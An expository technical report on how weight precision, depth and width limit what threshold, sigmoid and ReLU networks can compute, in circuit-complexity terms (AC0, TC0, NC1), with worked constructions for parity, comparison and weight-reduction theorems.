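# Bounded-precision deep networks: how weight bits, depth and width limit what they can compute

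## What is a bounded-precision network, and which circuits is it compared with?

A bounded-precision neural network is one in which every weight takes a limited number of bits to write down, as in any network that runs on a computer. Mathematicians often study an idealised version with real-number weights, but a single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information, so theorems about these networks can mislead about actual ones. Limiting precision makes a network a finite object built from simple parts, much like a Boolean circuit, which is an arrangement of logic gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Circuit complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how many gates, and how many layers of gates, a given function needs. Its classes of functions give the most exact description available of what a network of a given depth, size and precision can compute. Researchers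 proposed one of these classes, TC0, in the 1980s specifically as a model of neural networks (Liu, 2025, *Perfect diffusion is TC^0*).

### Neurons, layers and wires

A feedforward network consists of neurons joined by one-way connections that form no loops. A neuron with m incoming connections takes numbers x₁, …, xₘ and outputs φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b). The wᵢ are its weights, b is its bias, and the function φ is its activation. The network's input is n bits, except in discussions of continuous functions.

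The oldest activation function outputs 1 when its argument is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A neuron with this activation is a threshold gate (THR), which outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least the threshold θ = −b. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and approximates this step. Most modern networks use ReLU, which is max(0, z), or a variant of it.

A majority gate (MAJ) is a threshold gate whose integer weights are at most polynomial in n. It is named after the plain majority gate, which outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, 2019) builds the weighted gate from the plain one by negating and repeating inputs, so a weight of 3 becomes the same input connected three times. The weights are limited to polynomial size because larger weights would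 require too many repeated connections.

Depth is the number of layers, width is the largest number of neurons in a layer, size is the total number of neurons, and wires are the non-zero connections. Papers count layers differently. Arunachalam and colleagues count the layers between the input and the final output, which, read literally, excludes the output neuron. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) assigns depth 1 to the layer that takes the input variables. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, add a layer for a final neuron that only sums. From here on, the input variables do not count as a layer, but the output neuron does, even if it only sums. A single threshold gate therefore has depth 1, and a network with one hidden layer has depth 2.

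### What "precision" refers to

"Precision" can mean the magnitude of a weight, the number of bits needed to write the weight exactly, or the number of bits kept for a neuron's output. A theorem that holds for one meaning often fails for another.

For integer weights, a bound on magnitude also bounds the bit count, because an integer of absolute value W takes about log₂ W bits and a sign. Integer weights at most polynomial in n take O(log n) bits, while those with polynomially many bits can be exponentially large. Fractions can be small and still need many bits. For example, 2^(−40) takes forty binary places, while 1,000,000 takes only twenty bits. A theorem that bounds only magnitude therefore does not limit the number of digits after the binary point. Some of the results on sigmoid networks in *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* bound only magnitude,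 with real weights of polynomial size.

Krishnan and Mossel count bits in a way that covers both the size of a weight and its fractional part. A weight has B bits if it is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both below 2^B in absolute value. In this report, weight precision means a count of this sort. We can always clear the denominators in a threshold gate, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change the gate's output. For example, x₁/2 + x₂/3 ≥ 5/6 is equivalent to 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 5. But a gate with m weights may have m different denominators, and clearing them all can take on the order of mB bits per weight.

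Activation precision is separate from weight precision. A threshold gate outputs one bit however many bits its weights have, but a ReLU neuron outputs a number that can get longer with each layer. If the weights are B-bit integers and each neuron has at most w inputs, each layer can add about B + log₂ w bits, so after d layers the activations may need roughly d(B + log₂ w) bits. Rounding them to fewer bits along the way produces a different network, possibly a weaker one, even if the weights stay the same.

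### Computing a Boolean function

A Boolean function f assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. A network with a threshold gate on top outputs 0 or 1, so it computes f if its output equals f on all 2^n inputs. Under Krishnan and Mossel's definition, a network with a real-valued output computes f if its output exceeds 1/2 on exactly the inputs where f is 1.

This definition tolerates outputs that lie extremely close to the cut. To rule them out, one asks for separation. In the version that *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* uses, a network C computes f with separation ε if there is a cut τ between 0 and 1 such that C(x) ≤ τ whenever f(x) = 0 and C(x) > τ + ε whenever f(x) = 1. The separation is noticeable if ε is at least n^(−k) (up to a constant factor) for some constant k. With ε = 0 the network computes f "with no separation", a slightly unfortunate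 phrase, because there are only finitely many inputs and so some positive gap always exists. The phrase means that nothing stops the gap from shrinking as fast as it likes when n grows. (Arunachalam and colleagues ask for outputs of at least t + ε on one side and at most t − ε on the other, so their ε is half the gap.)

Separation matters because of rounding. If the gap is 1/n and the threshold is in the middle of it, errors that change the output by less than 1/(2n) don't affect the answer. If the gap is 2^(−n), a device that keeps fewer than n bits of the output may lose the answer. The size of the gap also means little without some limit on the weights or the range of the output, because multiplying the weights of a purely additive output neuron by 1,000 makes the gap 1,000 times as wide.

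### Parity of four bits, worked in full

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. A single threshold gate cannot compute it, even for two bits. Such a gate would need θ > 0 (so that the input 00 gives 0), w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ (so that 10 and 01 give 1), and w₁ + w₂ < θ (so that 11 gives 0). But adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, which contradicts the last. A single gate cannot compute the parity of four bits either, because fixing two of its inputs to 0 would give a gate that computes the parity of the other two.

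Two layers of threshold gates are enough to compute the parity of four bits. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ be the number of ones. The bottom layer has four gates, g₁ to g₄, whose weights are all 1, and gₖ outputs 1 when s ≥ k. The top gate has weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and outputs 1 when g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − g₄ ≥ 1.

| s | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ | g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − g₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
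| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network has depth 2, width 4, size 5 and 20 wires. No weight exceeds 1 in absolute value and no threshold exceeds 4, so every gate is a majority gate and the network is a MAJ of MAJ circuit (the first-named gate is on top).

Descriptions of this construction usually start with gates that output 1 when exactly k inputs are 1, one for each odd k, and an OR of them on top. An "exactly k" gate takes two layers of threshold gates, as Liu notes, so the circuit built literally this way has three layers. Two are enough because "exactly k" equals gₖ − gₖ₊₁, where gₖ outputs 1 when at least k inputs are 1, and the top gate can do this subtraction as part of its weighted sum.

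For n bits the same design needs n + 1 gates and n² + n wires. That wire count is close to the minimum for gates of this type at this depth, because a MAJ of MAJ circuit needs n² wires to compute parity, up to logarithmic factors, a result that *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* credits to Paturi and Saks. With ordinary logic gates, an OR of ANDs that computes parity needs one AND for every input with an odd number of ones, which is 2^(n−1) ANDs. Not counting the output gate, that is eight ANDs compared with four threshold gates for four bits, and about 6 × 10²⁹ compared with one hundred for a hundred bits.

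### A threshold gate from two ReLUs

Results about threshold gates apply to ReLU networks because two ReLU neurons can imitate one threshold gate. Take a gate with integer weights a₁, …, aₘ and an integer threshold θ, acting on bits y₁, …, yₘ, and let z = a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ − θ. Since z is an integer, the gate outputs 1 when z ≥ 0 and outputs 0 when z ≤ −1, with nothing in between. Krishnan and Mossel use the function

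h(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z).

The gadget gives 3 − 2 = 1 at z = 2 and 0 − 0 = 0 at z = −1. Its two terms differ by exactly 1 whenever z ≥ 0, and both are zero whenever z ≤ −1. The gadget has depth 2 and width 2, and its weights take O(log W) bits, where W bounds the sum of the absolute values of the aⱼ.

The gadget relies on the restriction to integers. At z = −1/2, for example, it outputs 1/2, which is neither of the two valid outputs. If the weights and the threshold are multiples of 2^(−k), multiplying them all by 2^k makes the step steep enough for the gadget to work again, but each weight then needs k more bits.

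Krishnan and Mossel put one gadget in place of each gate and turn a threshold circuit of depth d into a ReLU network of depth 2d. A more careful count gives d + 1, because the subtraction inside each gadget can move into the weights of the next layer, and only the last one needs a layer of its own. In the parity network the gadgets even share neurons. Gate gₖ becomes ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k), neighbouring gates have a term in common, and for four bits the alternating sum collapses to

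s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3).

For s = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 this equals 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. So four ReLU neurons and an output neuron that adds their weighted outputs compute parity exactly, with weights no larger than 2. One of the four ReLU neurons just passes on s, which is never negative.

### Why the comparison uses families

The parity network above takes only four inputs, so we can't draw conclusions about parity in general from it alone. A deeper problem with studying single circuits is that, as Liu notes, any one circuit is equivalent to a lookup table. For a fixed n, a table with 2^n entries can represent any function of n bits, and it makes no sense to ask whether its size is polynomial. Complexity theorists therefore work with a circuit family C₁, C₂, C₃, …, where Cₙ handles inputs of length n, and express size, depth and precision as functions of n. The parity networks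 form such a family, with depth 2, size n + 1 and weights of constant magnitude.

The definition doesn't require the circuits in a family to be related to one another. In particular, no single algorithm has to print Cₙ when given n. Families without that requirement are called non-uniform, and they can compute functions that no algorithm can. For example, given a list of all computer programs, let f be 1 on every string of length n if the n-th program eventually halts, and 0 if it does not. No algorithm computes f, since that would solve the halting problem. But a non-uniform family does, because f has the same value on all strings of length n, so Cₙ can ignore its input and output that value.

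So each length comes with extra information, called the "advice" for that length. In a family of networks, the weights can encode this advice. Liu's proof uses advice for a more ordinary purpose, which is to make a randomised computation deterministic. It hard-codes into each circuit a string of random-looking bits that works for all inputs of that length. A counting argument shows that such a string exists, but the proof gives no quick way to find it.

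Non-uniformity makes impossibility results stronger and existence results weaker. A proof that no non-uniform family of a given size computes f also rules out uniform families of that size. A proof that some non-uniform family computes f shows only that suitable weights exist, possibly without anyone being able to produce them.

### The classes

All the classes below allow polynomial size. They differ in their gates and in how depth may grow with n.

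| Class | Gates | Depth | An example function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT with any number of inputs | constant | adding two n-bit integers |
| TC0 | threshold gates | constant | parity |
| NC^k | AND, OR, NOT with at most two inputs | O(log^k n) | for k = 2, multiplying n matrices |
| AC^k | AND, OR, NOT with any number of inputs | O(log^k n) | for k = 1, finding whether a path exists in a directed graph |
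| P/poly | any of these | no limit | evaluating a given circuit on a given input |

Addition is in AC0 because a circuit can find all the carries at once. The carry into position i is 1 exactly when some lower position j has a 1 in both numbers and every position between j and i has a 1 in at least one of them. This condition is an OR of ANDs of ORs, so the depth needed to compute the carries does not grow with n.

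Multiplying n permutations of five objects is a problem in NC^1. A tree of pairwise products finishes in log₂ n rounds, and each round has constant depth even with two-input gates, because a permutation of five objects takes only seven bits. The total depth is therefore O(log n). The same tree can multiply n matrices of size n×n over a fixed finite field, but each pairwise product then includes sums of n terms and takes depth O(log n), so the total is O(log² n). *The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) relies on the fact that iterated matrix multiplication is in NC^2.

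Finding a path is similar, but wide gates help. Let A be the table whose entry (i, j) is 1 if i = j or an edge runs from i to j. Then j is within two steps of i if, for some k, entries (i, k) and (k, j) are both 1, which takes one layer of ANDs and one OR to check. Repeating this about log₂ n times covers paths of every length, at depth O(log n). P/poly contains every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time, plus oddities like the halting example above.

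The classes form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC^1 ⊆ AC^1 ⊆ NC^2 ⊆ AC^2 ⊆ … ⊆ P/poly.

A threshold gate can compute AND (its m inputs sum to at least m), OR (they sum to at least 1) or NOT (−x ≥ 0), so AC0 lies inside TC0. NC^k lies inside AC^k because a two-input gate is a special case of a gate with any number of inputs. AC^k lies inside NC^(k+1) because an O(log n)-depth tree of two-input gates can replace a gate that has polynomially many inputs.

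TC0 is contained in NC^1 because a circuit of logarithmic depth can add up the many numbers in a threshold gate. In each round, the circuit replaces every three numbers with two that have the same total, one made of the column sums without carries and the other of the carries. This takes constant depth per round, whereas adding the numbers in pairs would take logarithmic depth per round, which is too much. After O(log n) rounds two numbers remain, and the circuit adds them and compares the sum with the threshold. The argument needs integer weights with polynomially many bits, which every threshold gate can be given without changing what it computes. TC0 comes up more than any other class because constant-depth networks of polynomial size and suitably limited precision compute exactly the functions in it.

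### Which inclusions are strict

Only the first inclusion in the chain, AC0 in TC0, has been proved strict. Parity separates the two classes. It is in TC0, but Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in 1984 that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomial size to compute it. Depth also matters within AC0. For every depth d, there is an explicit function that polynomial-size circuits can compute at depth d but that needs more than polynomial size at depth d − 1, a result that Krishnan and Mossel trace to Sipser and Håstad. Below AC0 is NC0, where each output depends on a constant number of inputs. NC0 is strictly smaller than AC0 because OR depends on all its inputs.

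No such theorem is known for TC0 or the classes above it. Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P/poly, although hardly any complexity theorist believes they are equal. In July 2026, Krishnan and Mossel described super-polynomial lower bounds against general TC0 circuits as a central open problem. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, no such bound is known at depth three, even for polynomial integer weights, and the best lower bound at that depth is about n^1.5 gates.

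AI systems produced results close to this area in the second half of 2026, but none changed the chain. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, lists forty families of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions a separation of TC^0 from NC^1. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP on 23 November and that OpenAI proved it later the same day. That theorem shows that algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix. It does not separate any of the Boolean classes here, and P versus NP was still open when Aaronson wrote the next day.

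The best recent result for Boolean circuits without a depth limit is more modest. An OpenAI preprint of 24 November contains a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list differ. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) carries the bound over to circuits of two-input gates with a computer-checked proof. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), the bound grows as n times a power of log n for a list of n items, whereas earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear. Placing a function outside P/poly would require a bound that grows faster than every polynomial.

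Some limits on what networks can compute are therefore proven, while others are only conjectured. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates provably cannot compute parity at polynomial size. Whether TC^0 circuits, and the networks equivalent to them, can multiply n permutations of five objects is still open, though the conjecture is that they cannot. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC^1, so the conjecture is true if and only if TC^0 and NC^1 differ.

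## How many bits do the weights of threshold gates need?

A threshold gate can have any real numbers as weights, but the argument that places TC^0 inside NC^1 assumed integer weights with polynomially many bits. This assumption is safe because a gate with n inputs never needs more than about ½ n log₂ n bits per weight, though some gates need nearly that many. Adding one layer to a polynomial-size circuit reduces the bits needed per weight to O(log n).

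### Muroga's bound for a single gate

Some finite precision is enough for any threshold gate. A gate on n bits has only 2^n possible inputs, so we can move the threshold slightly to leave a gap on both sides, and rounding the weights finely enough then changes no output. But the gap may be tiny, so this argument gives no limit on the number of digits. Muroga, Toda and Takasu had found a limit by 1961, and according to *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009), others rediscovered it several times.

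The proof, which Håstad recalls in *On the size of weights for threshold gates*, is simpler with inputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. (Substituting 2x − 1 for each input converts back, which doubles the weights and shifts the threshold.) The gate outputs the sign of

H(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

and we can assume that H(x) is never zero. Scaling the weights up makes |H(x)| at least 1 on every input. Many choices of weights satisfy this condition and give the right signs. Take one for which |H(x)| is exactly 1 on as many inputs as possible, and call those inputs tight.

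The tight inputs determine the weights. Suppose they did not. Then we could change the weights gradually in some direction while H stayed the same on every tight input. H would change at some other input, and we could choose between the direction and its reverse so that H moved towards zero there. When |H| first fell to 1 at an input that was not tight before, the weights would still be valid but would have more tight inputs than the maximum, which is a contradiction.

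So n + 1 of the equations H(x) = ±1 fix the n + 1 unknown weights. Cramer's rule expresses each weight as a ratio of two determinants, with the same denominator for all of them. Multiplying every weight by that denominator leaves integers, each equal to a determinant of size n + 1 whose entries are all −1 or 1. Each row of such a matrix is a vector of length √(n+1), and Hadamard's inequality bounds the determinant by the product of these lengths, (n+1)^((n+1)/2). Adding the first row to all the others turns their entries into −2, 0 or 2, so every one of these determinants is divisible by 2^n, and we can divide this factor out. The integer weights that remain satisfy

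|wᵢ| ≤ 2^(−n) (n+1)^((n+1)/2) = 2^(O(n log n)).

For three inputs, the bound on each weight is 2, and x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) needs a weight of 2. For a hundred inputs, the bound allows about 236 bits per weight.

The bound depends on the number of unknown weights, not on the number of conditions, which is 2^n. *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) uses a version that holds for any finite system of linear inequalities with integer coefficients, and also applies it to networks with piecewise-linear neurons.

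### Comparing two numbers

Some very ordinary functions need exponentially large weights. Let X and Y be three-bit numbers with binary digits x₃x₂x₁ and y₃y₂y₁. The natural gate for deciding whether X ≥ Y, which Kılıç (2024) uses as an example in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Representations*, outputs 1 when

4x₃ + 2x₂ + x₁ − 4y₃ − 2y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.

For X = 5 and Y = 6 the sum is −1, so the output is 0.

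No gate with smaller integer weights computes this function. Suppose a gate computes it with integer weights a₃, a₂, a₁ on the digits of X and −b₃, −b₂, −b₁ on the digits of Y, and an integer threshold t. Six pairs of numbers X and Y are enough to show that the weights must be at least this large.

| X | Y | Correct output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | b₁ ≥ 1 − t |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | a₁ ≥ b₁ + t ≥ 1 |
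| 1 | 2 | 0 | b₂ ≥ a₁ + 1 − t ≥ 2 − t |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | a₂ ≥ b₂ + t ≥ 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | b₃ ≥ a₁ + a₂ + 1 − t ≥ 4 − t |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | a₃ ≥ b₃ + t ≥ 4 |

The pair X = Y = 0 must give 1, so t ≤ 0, and the weights on Y must also be at least 1, 2 and 4. The same argument applies to longer numbers, with the minimum weight doubling at each digit. A single gate that compares two 32-bit numbers needs a weight of at least 2^31, which is over two billion. For n inputs in total, the largest weight is at least 2^(n/2 − 1). A single majority gate therefore cannot compute comparison, although a single threshold gate can.

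### A gate that needs n log n bits

Comparison needs about n/2 bits per weight, still below Muroga's upper bound of ½ n log₂ n. Håstad closed this gap in 1994 by constructing the following function. Let n = 2^m, and read the n input bits, again −1 or 1, as the truth table of a function f on m bits. There are also n parity functions on m bits, one for each subset of the m positions. The correlation of f with a parity function is the number of places where the two agree minus the number where they differ. Håstad lists the parities from small subsets to large ones, so that neighbouring subsets differ in at most two elements. His function outputs the sign of the last nonzero correlation in the list.

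A single threshold gate can compute this. Each correlation is a weighted sum of the input bits and is at most n in absolute value. If the correlations in the list have weights 1, n+1, (n+1)², and so on, the last non-zero one outweighs all the earlier ones together.

It is harder to show that every valid choice of weights grows almost this fast. For each parity on k ≥ 2 positions, Håstad constructs an input on which the gate gives the wrong answer unless that parity's weight is more than 2^(k−1) − 1 times the previous weight. The average subset has m/2 = ½ log₂ n elements, so after n steps the weights have grown by a factor of roughly 2^(½ n log₂ n − n). The bound in the exact theorem is smaller by a further factor of about n·e^(4n^0.585). For n = 1,024, it shows that weights of about 3,750 bits are necessary, while Muroga's upper bound is about 4,100 bits.

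### What a typical gate needs

Håstad's function is an extreme case, and counting gives a better idea of what most gates need. Think of the n + 1 weights of a gate (including w₀) as a point in a space with n + 1 dimensions. Each input x defines a plane through the origin of that space, where H(x) = 0. Points on one side of the plane output 1 on x, and points on the other side output 0. The 2^n planes together cut the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one threshold function. A nineteenth-century bound by Schläfli on the number of such regions gives at most

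2 · [C(2^n − 1, 0) + C(2^n − 1, 1) + … + C(2^n − 1, n)]

threshold functions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For n = 2 this is 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is exact: of the 16 functions of two bits, only parity and its negation are missing. Irmatov (2020), in *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions*, proved that the last term alone, 2 · C(2^n − 1, n), gives the right count for large n. Its logarithm is close to n², so there are about 2^(n²) threshold functions.

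With B bits per weight, n + 1 weights can describe at most 2^(B(n+1)) functions, so B must be nearly n to cover even half of the threshold functions. For 100 inputs, that means about 94 bits per weight, while 236 bits are always enough.

It is less clear whether roughly n bits are also enough for most threshold functions. If we pick the weights as a random point on a sphere, O(n) bits suffice with very high probability, but Håstad was unsure whether this reflects typical threshold functions or just the way of picking them. This method favours functions that occupy large regions of the sphere, which tolerate coarse rounding. The difference between n and n log n bits rarely matters in complexity theory, since both are polynomial.

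### Trading large weights for one more layer

Muroga's bound extends to circuits one gate at a time. Each gate in a threshold circuit receives bits and outputs a bit, so new weights in one gate don't disturb the others. Every polynomial-size threshold circuit with real weights therefore has an equivalent with the same wiring and polynomially many bits per weight. (Sigmoid neurons pass on real numbers, so weight bounds for their networks need a different argument.)

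Reducing this to O(log n) bits means changing the wiring. Siu and Bruck showed that majority circuits of depth 2d + 1 can replace threshold circuits of depth d. They conjectured that d + 2 layers would be enough, and asked whether a single threshold gate needs three layers of majority gates. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov proved in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates* that two layers are enough for one gate, though they had at first expected it to need three, and that d + 1 layers are enough for a circuit of any constant depth d.

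Goldmann and Karpinski give the clearest construction in *Simulating Threshold Circuits by Majority Circuits*. It starts with one gate that outputs the sign of F(x), a weighted sum that has large integer weights and is never zero. It then finds this sign from a rough, scaled-down copy of the sum.

Suppose |F(x)| lies between 2^l and 2^(l+1). We multiply every weight by m/2^l, for a moderately large m, and round down. The new sum has the same sign as F(x), and its absolute value lies between about m and 2m. Since l depends on x, the circuit tries every value of l and checks whether the sum's absolute value falls in this range. With m = 100 and F(x) = 700, the right value is l = 9, which gives 700 × 100/512 ≈ 137. The values l = 8 and l = 10 give about 273 and 68, both outside the range from 100 to 200.

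Four threshold gates can check the window. Write [A] for 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Then

D(y) = [y ≥ m] − [y ≥ 2m] + [y > −m] − [y > −2m]

equals 1 if m ≤ y < 2m, −1 if −2m < y ≤ −m, and 0 otherwise. So D gives the sign of the sum when the sum is in the window and contributes nothing when it isn't.

For small l the scaled weights are still enormous. Goldmann and Karpinski make all the weights small by replacing each with its remainder modulo a prime p somewhat larger than m². This changes the sum by a multiple of p. Since there are only n + 1 weights, about n/2 multiples in either direction cover all the possibilities, and the circuit applies D to the sum shifted by each of these multiples.

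This works for most inputs but not all. If |F(x)| is very close to a power of two, rounding can push the sum out of the window at the right l. At a wrong l, a sum far outside the window can leave a remainder inside it, as p + 150 does in the example. Goldmann and Karpinski handle both errors by averaging over pairs (α, p), where α is a whole number from 1 to m that multiplies F without changing its sign, and p is one of the first m² primes above m². Let W be the largest weight or 2^n, whichever is greater. With m = 128 (log W)³, at most a fraction 1/(4 log W) of the pairs cause an error on any given input. A correct pair contributes 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of F(x), and a faulty pair contributes at most 2 + 3 log W in absolute value. The faulty pairs can therefore shift the average by only a little over 3/4, while the correct ones contribute nearly 1 in absolute value, so the average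 has the right sign on every input.

The circuit includes all m³ pairs, so no randomness remains. Its first layer consists of threshold gates that read the inputs, and its second layer is a single gate that takes the sign of their weighted sum. The weights are O((log W)^8) and the number of wires is O((log W)^12). Because log W is O(n log n) by Muroga's bound, both are polynomial in n. These sizes are still far from practical. For a gate with a hundred inputs and weights as large as Muroga's bound allows, m is about 1.7 billion, so there are about 5 × 10²⁷ pairs.

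In a deeper circuit, every gate gets a replacement of this kind. Each replacement is a weighted sum of threshold gates that can merge into the weighted sums of the next layer, as the subtraction inside the ReLU gadget did. Goldmann and Karpinski build one copy of the whole circuit for each pair (α, p), use that pair in all of the copy's gates, and average over the copies at the top. Only the averaging needs a new layer, and if the top gate of the original circuit already has small weights, it can do the averaging itself and the depth stays the same.

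The earlier proof by Goldmann and colleagues used random multipliers as large as 2^(2n) and showed only that a suitable polynomial-size set of them exists, so the resulting circuits are non-uniform, with the multipliers as advice. Goldmann and colleagues also replaced large weights one layer at a time, which makes the exponent in the circuit's size grow exponentially with depth. Goldmann and Karpinski made the circuits explicit and kept their size polynomial even when the depth grows with n. One question they left open is whether majority circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, without negative weights, can replace a threshold gate that has no negative weights.

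The exchange helps in designing shallow circuits, because a designer can use large weights freely and remove them at the end. Siu and Roychowdhury used this method to multiply two n-bit numbers with three layers of majority gates. Two layers of polynomial size are not enough.

### Where large weights matter at depth two

The comparison function shows that the extra layer is sometimes necessary when d = 1. It is also necessary when d = 2, though this is harder to prove. A depth-two circuit can have large weights in its top gate, in its bottom gates, in both or in neither, which gives four classes. At polynomial size, they form a chain:

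MAJ of MAJ = MAJ of THR ⊊ THR of MAJ ⊊ THR of THR.

| Classes | Relation | Function in the larger class only |
|---|---|---|
| MAJ of MAJ, MAJ of THR | equal | none |
| MAJ of THR, THR of MAJ | strictly contained | sign of an exponentially weighted sum of two-bit parities |
| THR of MAJ, THR of THR | strictly contained | whether the last block where two strings are identical has an odd number |

The equality is the special case of the exchange in which the top gate already has small weights. Large weights in the bottom gates therefore add no computational power when the top gate is a majority gate.

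To show that large weights in the top gate increase what a network can compute, Goldmann and colleagues use a function p(x, y) of 4n² bits x and 2n bits y. It computes parities, each of one bit from x and one from y, adds them up (as −1 or 1) with weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1), and outputs the sign of the total, counting zero as positive. Each parity is a difference of two small threshold gates, as in the four-bit parity network, so p is in THR of MAJ.

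The proof that p is not in MAJ of MAJ uses a communication protocol between two people, one of whom knows x and the other y. Suppose a MAJ of MAJ circuit computes some function of x and y, and the absolute values of its top gate's weights add up to w. The two people pick a bottom gate at random, with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight in the top gate, and use its output (negated if that weight is negative) as their guess. The guess is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2w) on every input. Evaluating the gate takes O(log n) bits of communication, because the first person can send her part of the weighted sum, which is a small integer. So every function in MAJ of MAJ has an O(log n)-bit protocol that beats a coin flip by at least one over a polynomial in n.

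No such protocol exists for p. Goldmann and colleagues prove that a protocol's advantage over a coin flip after d bits of communication is at most about 2^d √n / 2^(n/2). A MAJ of MAJ circuit for p therefore needs exponentially many gates or exponentially large weights. The argument does not apply to a top gate with large weights, because w is then exponential and 1/(2w) is negligible.

The more familiar inner product function can't separate MAJ of MAJ circuits from THR of MAJ circuits, because both need exponential size to compute it. This function takes two n-bit strings and outputs the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1. Hajnal, Maass, Pudlák and colleagues proved the lower bound for MAJ of MAJ circuits. *New algorithms and lower bounds for circuits with linear threshold gates* (2014) attributes the one for THR of MAJ circuits to Forster and colleagues.

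Chattopadhyay and Mande (2017) proved the last strict inclusion in *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy*. Their function takes two strings, each cut into numbered blocks, and tests whether the last block in which the strings are identical has an odd number. A THR of THR circuit of linear size can compute it. To test whether two blocks are equal, we can read each as a binary number and check whether their difference, which is a single weighted sum, is 0. An exact threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum equals a target value, can perform this test. It is the difference of two threshold gates, just as "exactly k" was in the parity network. The top gate combines the results using weights that alternate in sign and grow exponentially, so the last pair of equal blocks determines the sign of the sum.

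The lower bound represents the function as a table of −1s and 1s, with a row for each possible first string and a column for each possible second string. The sign rank of the table is the smallest rank of any real matrix whose entries have the same signs. A majority gate's table has low rank, because the gate's output depends on the first string only through that string's contribution to the weighted sum, which takes polynomially many values. The top gate takes the sign of a weighted sum of such tables, and the rank of that sum is at most the sum of their ranks, whatever the weights. A THR of MAJ circuit with s gates and two n-bit inputs therefore has sign rank at most about sn. Chattopadhyay and Mande prove that their function has exponentially large sign rank, and that THR of MAJ circuits for n bits in total need size 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))).

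The same proof shows that a small THR of THR circuit can compute a function with exponentially large sign rank, so a large sign rank alone can't show that a function is outside THR of THR. The exchange places THR of THR inside depth-three majority circuits, but nobody has proved that this inclusion is strict. The inner product function is a natural candidate for proving it, because three layers of majority gates compute it. However, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* cites a lower bound for threshold circuits with unrestricted weights that is only linear in n.

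THR of THR circuits can be partly reduced to small weights without adding a full layer of threshold gates. *Toward Super-Polynomial Size Lower Bounds for Depth-Two Threshold Circuits* (2018) rewrites a polynomial-size THR of THR circuit as an OR of 2^(O(εn)) MAJ of MAJ circuits, each of polynomial size, for any constant ε > 0. Because the OR still combines exponentially many circuits, known lower bounds for MAJ of MAJ do not carry over directly. According to *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025), proving super-polynomial lower bounds has been a major open problem for decades, even when the top gate only outputs a weighted sum of exact threshold gates.

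At depth three or more, nobody knows whether large weights ever let a circuit use one fewer layer. Proving that they do would require a super-polynomial lower bound on the size of depth-three majority circuits, and nobody has proved one.

### Circuits with very small weights

Polynomial weights can still be as large as n⁸, the size the general construction gives for comparing two n-bit numbers. Kılıç studies how small the weights can be in depth-two circuits for particular functions without making the circuits asymptotically larger than the smallest known. Part of the motivation is hardware, since a chip whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 needs no multipliers.

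Testing whether two numbers are equal shows what is possible. A single exact threshold gate can do it with weights that are powers of two, as in the comparison gate. For three-bit numbers, let dᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ, which is −1, 0 or 1. The two equations

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0 and d₁ − d₂ = 0

hold together only if all three differences are zero. The second gives d₁ = d₂, so the first becomes 2d₁ + d₃ = 0, and d₃ is too small to cancel 2d₁ unless both are zero. Two exact threshold gates with weights of ±1, and a third on top to check that both output 1, therefore replace one gate with weights up to 4. Kılıç builds larger systems of this kind from Hadamard matrices, which are square matrices of −1s and 1s with perpendicular rows. For two eight-bit numbers, five exact threshold gates are enough, including the top one.

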